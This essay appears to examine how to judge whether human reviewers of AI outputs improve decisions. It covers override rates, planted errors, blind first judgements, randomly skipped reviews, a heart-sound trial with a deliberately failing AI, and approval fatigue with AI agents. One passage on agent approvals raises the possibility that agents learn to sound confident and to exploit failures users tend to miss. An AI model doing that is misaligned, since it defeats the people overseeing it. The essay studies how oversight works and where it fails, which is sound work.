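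Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. A reviewer catches 30% of the errors and wrongly reverses 0.5% of the correct decisions. She corrects 30 of the 100 errors but introduces about 50 new ones (0.5% of 9,900), so the final decisions contain about 20 more errors than the AI would have made alone. She lowers accuracy even though she is 60 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one, because there are 99 correct decisions for every wrong one.

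Her review can still be worthwhile. If the AI's errors are missed cancers and her wrong reversals only lead to unnecessary second scans, the hospital might consider a missed error ten times as bad as a wrong reversal. If a wrong reversal counts as 1 unit of harm, she prevents 300 units and causes about 50. In this example, her review reduces harm whenever a missed error is more than 1.65 times as bad as a wrong reversal.

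The table shows what happens if she keeps the same habits while the AI changes:

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Net gain, both mistakes equally bad | Net gain, missed error ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 48 | +102 | +1,452 |
| 1% | 30 | 50 | −20 | +250 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 50 | −47 | −20 |

With the ten-to-one weighting, she stops being useful once the AI is wrong less than about once in 600 decisions. So a hospital that approved her role when it bought the AI could be wrong about it two upgrades later, even though she works exactly as before. These figures also leave out her time. In the middle row, 10,000 reviews produce a gain of 250, so a review is worth doing only if the time it takes counts for less than a fortieth of a wrong reversal.

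The weighting matters here, as it does for boundary regret. Wrongly dismissing a cancer that the AI found is as bad as a cancer the AI missed. If the reviewer sometimes does this, a hospital that applies the ten-to-one weighting to everything would make her look much better than she is. The hospital should sort both corrections and wrong reversals by the harm they prevent or cause.

### What a low override rate can mean

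The reviewer in the example overrides about 80 decisions in 10,000, or 0.8%. Other reviewers could have the same rate and very different effects on the same AI:

| How the reviewer chooses what to override | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only genuine errors | 80 | 80 | 0 | +80 |
| Catches 30% of errors, reverses 0.5% of correct outputs | 80 | 30 | 50 | −20 |
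| Picks cases at random | 80 | 1 | 79 | −78 |

A reviewer who rarely changes an AI's output may be an excellent reviewer of an excellent AI, or may have stopped reading. Frequent changes are no better as evidence of real oversight, since a person can greatly influence the output without improving it.

The override rate is more useful if the hospital also knows the AI's error rate. If the AI makes 100 errors and the reviewer overrides 40 decisions, she has missed at least 60 errors. If she overrides 250, at most 100 of those overrides can be right, so at least 150 are wrong. Any reviewer of yes-or-no decisions who overrides more than twice as often as the AI errs must be making the final decisions less accurate than the AI's own. To learn the error rate, the hospital has to establish the right answer for a sample of cases, including some that nobody overrode.

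Changes in the rate are also hard to interpret. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest tracking whether a reviewer disagrees less over time or as the work gets more complex, which might mean she is giving in to the AI. But she would also disagree less if the AI had improved. They also suggest tracking review times. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the work gets more complex, the reviewer may be paying less attention. She may just have become faster with experience, though.

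Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start changing how they work to score well on the measure. A reviewer who knows that her employer wants evidence of independence can change a few harmless words in every tenth report. Hennis's test would encourage this if an auditor looked only at how often she disagreed.

### Planted errors, blind judgements and skipped reviews

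A more direct test is to plant known errors among the AI's outputs and count how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and suggest that an employer could respond to missed errors by giving the reviewer a break, a different task or retraining. If the radiologist signed off on a planted error, the hospital would have to intercept it before it reached a patient.

Planted errors give a quick estimate of c, the share of errors caught. If a reviewer catches 30 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 39%. Estimating s, the share of correct outputs spoiled, is much harder because wrong reversals are rare. Suppose the hospital also mixes in 1,000 outputs that it knows to be correct, and she reverses five. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.16% to 1.2%. Over 10,000 decisions with a 1% error rate, she would then correct between 21 and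 39 errors and spoil between 16 and 115 correct outputs. The test would show that she is paying attention and has some skill, but not whether she improves accuracy.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Catching an obvious mistake, such as a report on the wrong leg, shows that the reviewer is reading but is little evidence that she can spot a faint tumour. If the hospital plants many errors, she may expect them and look harder than usual.

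Another test is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the AI's, which helps to separate agreement from deference. If her first judgements match the AI's in 85% of cases and her final decisions match it in 99%, she must have switched to the AI's judgement in at least 14% of cases. If the hospital knows the right answers, it can check whether those changes helped. But she has to do the whole job without the AI first, so the hospital loses most of the time it hoped to save. The results may also not apply to a radiologist who sees the AI's draft first.

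The most direct way to measure the marginal human contribution is to skip the review at random. A hospital sends some of the AI's reports out unreviewed, has the reviewer check the rest, and compares the outcomes. This also captures effects that comparing the AI's drafts with the signed reports would miss, such as harm to patients who wait longer for their results because a person has to read them.

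Skipping human review takes a long time to produce a clear result when the AI is good. By the usual rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting a loss of 20 correct decisions in 10,000 would take more than 40,000 decisions in each group. Skipping review can also be unethical or illegal. A company that skipped the review of a driver's suspension would be making the kind of decision that Article 22 restricts. Skipping would be easier to justify for low-risk outputs, or where someone could review the skipped cases soon afterwards and still reverse the decisions.

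#### Outcomes that nobody sees

All of these tests except planted errors depend on finding out who was right, and the reviewer's decision can prevent that. Suppose patients get a follow-up scan only if the signed report mentions a possible disease. Of the reviewer's 30 corrections, 25 add a disease the AI missed and five remove a false alarm. Of her 50 wrong reversals, 40 dismiss a real disease and ten add a false alarm.

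The follow-up scans will confirm 25 good overrides and reveal ten bad ones. The 40 patients whose disease she dismissed get no scan, so they look healthy in the hospital's records. Those records show a net gain of 15 correct decisions, when she has actually caused a net loss of 20. Random skipping only partly solves this, because the hospital still can't see what happened to patients whom the AI wrongly declared healthy. It would also have to follow up a random sample of patients with normal reports.

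#### Effects on the people who build the AI

Even a perfect comparison of reviewed and unreviewed outputs would miss any effect that the prospect of review has on the AI's developers. If they know that radiologists will examine their product every day, they may test it more thoroughly, which would improve every output, including those that skip review. Researchers would then credit the improvement to the AI, although the developers might not have done the extra testing without the radiologists.

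The effect could also go the other way, with developers taking less care because they expect someone else to catch the mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues complain that AI companies tell users to check outputs while giving them almost no means of doing it well. The Joint Committee objects that large technology companies can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. To estimate this effect, researchers would have to compare developers who expect a human check with developers who don't, and the two groups would probably differ in many other ways.

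### Doctors with a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a trial of what happens when an AI gets worse while a doctor is using it. In the trial, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Each participant heard four blocks of ten recordings, and five recordings in each block were abnormal.

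The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In fact, they had set its recommendations by hand to be right 90% of the time in the first block, then 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a clue that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then change it.

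In the first block, participants using the AI were right 81% of the time, so their marginal contribution was about −9 percentage points. In the last block, the AI was always wrong. Participants accepted its wrong answer 42% of the time and were right the other 58%, so their marginal contribution was +58 points. By this measure, they were most useful when patients would have been at the greatest risk, because any correct answer was an improvement on the AI's.

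The results look much worse when compared with unaided doctors. Participants who answered before seeing the AI showed no detectable change in unaided accuracy across the four blocks, and in the last three blocks this accuracy was higher than participants' accuracy with the AI. So the doctors did better than the failing AI alone, but using it lowered their accuracy. None of the four blocks showed human-AI synergy.

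The results also suggest how often participants reversed the AI's correct recommendations. The AI made only one error in the first block. If participants caught it 58% of the time, as they did with errors in the last block, they must have wrongly reversed about 16% of the correct recommendations to end up with 81% accuracy. People with those two rates would raise an AI's accuracy only if it was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. These estimates are rough because the last block was unusual.

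Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation did not help. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the group that answered first got 52% of its final answers right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. Anyone who answered first and then switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one.

Schlicker and colleagues think the participants may have doubted themselves more than they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. Even their confidence before seeing the recommendation fell, although they were no less accurate. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, while 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

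This evidence is worrying, but the task was artificial. The participants had no patient to examine, the AI deteriorated within a single session, and the blocks always came in the same order. A hospital AI might fail in ways that are harder to notice, or a doctor might have other information that made the failure obvious. The mismatched pictures in the last block also make it hard to tell what caused the results there.

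The trial weakens the case for using a blind first judgement to protect decisions, but it doesn't weaken the case for using one to test them. Without the recorded first answers, the researchers could not have shown that the AI was making doctors worse. If a hospital collected such answers from all its doctors, it might also notice growing disagreement with the AI and investigate, even if no individual doctor had noticed a problem. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once.

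### Approving an agent's requests

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, often ask their users for permission to run a command or change a file. The approval rate is the share of these requests that users accept. It is the complement of the override rate and is ambiguous in the same way. If ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a user who refuses exactly those ten has an approval rate of 99%, and so does a user who refuses ten harmless requests and approves every dangerous one.

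Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way agents are currently designed makes careful approval unlikely. Users have to pursue their own goal, follow a long and fast-moving record of the agent's work, and judge the safety of each step. After many routine requests they develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Most requests are fine, so users get little practice at spotting the ones that aren't, and over time they may lose the skills to do the task themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared to take over when a machine fails as the machine does more of the work.

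They also think the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training may make agents sound more fluent and confident, which will make their plans even easier to approve without thinking. An agent might also learn which kinds of failure users tend to miss.

The argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper with no new experiment. Much of the paper's evidence concerns other kinds of automation or comes from developers describing their own loss of attention. Its claim about reduced brain connectivity rests on early evidence from people who wrote essays with an AI. None of this evidence compares how many bad actions users of agents catch at first with how many they catch after a year.

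Mitchell and colleagues question the expectation, held by some people, that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, so a user has to understand a plan while the agent is carrying it out. They are more sympathetic to the view that better tools will help, and they propose many changes themselves. For example, a company could let an agent take safe steps without asking and group the remaining ones for review. If a user has 83 minutes a day for approvals, cutting the number of requests from 1,000 to 50 would raise the time available for each from five seconds to 100. The company could also require breaks, stop rewarding people for the amount of work they approve, and have someone other than the agent's user approve risky actions.

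There is some evidence that a better display would have useful information to show. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined the records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The errors typically started about a fifth of the way through, so software that pointed out the contradiction could give a person plenty of time to step in.

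But all 95 of these runs had failed, so the study doesn't show how often similar contradictions occur in successful runs. Suppose agents fail in 10% of runs and the software gives a warning in 72% of those, but also in 20% of the successful runs. Only 29% of its warnings would then come from failed runs, and users might soon learn to dismiss them. In addition, an AI model did the annotation, and contradictions are easier to recognise in a run that is known to have failed.

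In a three-month field study by Faas and colleagues, eight university tutors reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. Partway through, the researchers gave them a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a way to share interesting ones with colleagues. The tutors liked both and found the work more stimulating, but they still didn't know whether their corrections mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't fix this if the organisation never connects the reviewers' work to what the system does next.

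Better design can probably restore some of what Mitchell and colleagues think agents take away, especially by reducing the number of approval requests. It is less clear whether design can keep someone alert to a failure they have never seen. A company that redesigns its approval system could test this by planting the same kinds of dangerous and harmless requests before and after the change, then comparing how many of each its users refuse.

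### Rare and grave failures

Average contribution can show the value of a reviewer whose job is to prevent rare disasters, as long as the average accounts for how bad those disasters would be. Suppose one AI decision in 100,000 would cause a disaster 50,000 times as bad as a wrong reversal, and the reviewer would stop 30% of these disasters. If a wrong reversal counts as one unit of harm, she prevents an average of 15,000 units over 100,000 decisions. If she wrongly reverses 0.5% of the other decisions, she causes only about 500 units, so she is well worth having.

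An evaluation based on 10,000 decisions would probably lead to the opposite conclusion. It would have a 90% chance of including no disaster, and in that case it would show the 50 outputs she spoiled and no benefit to offset them. Even after 10,000 decisions without a disaster, the hospital could only be reasonably sure that the true rate was below three in 10,000, which is 30 times the rate in this example.

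Strictly, this is an objection to how the average is estimated. The reviewer's expected contribution is still an average, and it is positive once disasters count at their full weight, but we can't estimate it from ordinary operation in any reasonable time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* makes a related distinction between kinds of effective oversight, in which a person may take over when the AI reaches its limits, detect its errors, or achieve synergy with it. Someone who is there only to take over could do that job well without ever improving the AI's routine decisions.

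However, the possibility of rare disasters can be used to justify almost any reviewer. In the example, the reviewer's value depends on the assumption that she would stop 30% of them. If she would stop none, the hospital gets 500 units of harm and a false sense of security, and its daily records look the same. There is good reason to doubt the assumption, because Bainbridge's irony applies most strongly to rare failures, which operators have had the least practice handling. In the heart-sound trial, most participants didn't report a problem even though the AI had failed completely and the sounds no longer matched the pictures.

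An organisation that wants a person to be a safeguard against disaster should therefore have to show that she can do the job. It can run drills with simulated failures, as airlines do with pilots, and vary them so that people can't prepare for a particular one. The drills should include false alarms, because shutting down a working system can be dangerous too. People may suspect a drill, so the results probably overstate how well they would do during ordinary work. If they do badly even in drills, the organisation needs another safeguard.

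### Someone to answer for the decision

People may also want a human reviewer for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Crick cites work by Crootof and colleagues on the roles a person can have in an automated process, which include justifying a decision, being accountable for it and slowing it down. A defendant may reasonably want a judge to hear her case even if an algorithm would reach the same decision slightly more often. She can explain herself to the judge, ask for reasons and appeal. For her, the judge's involvement is part of being treated fairly, and a value function that scores only the final decision leaves that out.

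Some of this can still be measured. Suppose Uber made a million decisions about drivers and wrongly suspended 100 of them, and a reviewer reinstated 20 of those after they complained. Overall accuracy would rise by only 0.002 percentage points, but 20 people would get their income back. An evaluation of the reviewer's work should look at the drivers who challenged a decision, how long they waited, and how often she was right to change it or leave it alone. In the real case, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator received the drivers' collective complaint in 2020, six years before the fine.

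The argument from accountability is weak when the person can't affect the decision. A radiologist at an approval gate may have her name on 1,000 reports but time to read only 100. She is answerable in that the hospital can blame her, but a patient who complains won't learn why the report was wrong or get anyone to prevent the next mistake. The arrangement may even reduce accountability by drawing attention away from the managers who set her workload and the company that built the AI. The Joint Committee thinks those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for doing so.

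How to judge oversight depends on the purpose an organisation gives for its reviewer. If it says that she makes decisions more accurate or safer, it should have to show that her contribution is positive, weighting serious errors properly and using drills to test her on errors too rare to observe. If it wants her to hear people's objections and answer for the result, she doesn't have to improve decisions on average, but she needs the authority and time to change them.

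The average is still useful in that second case, because it shows how many errors the arrangement adds. In the example with a 1% error rate, having a person answer for every decision means about 20 more wrong decisions in every 10,000. Many people would accept that in a criminal court, but fewer would accept it in a laboratory that reads blood tests, where patients mostly want the right result and the laboratory could give them a person to complain to without having her check every test.
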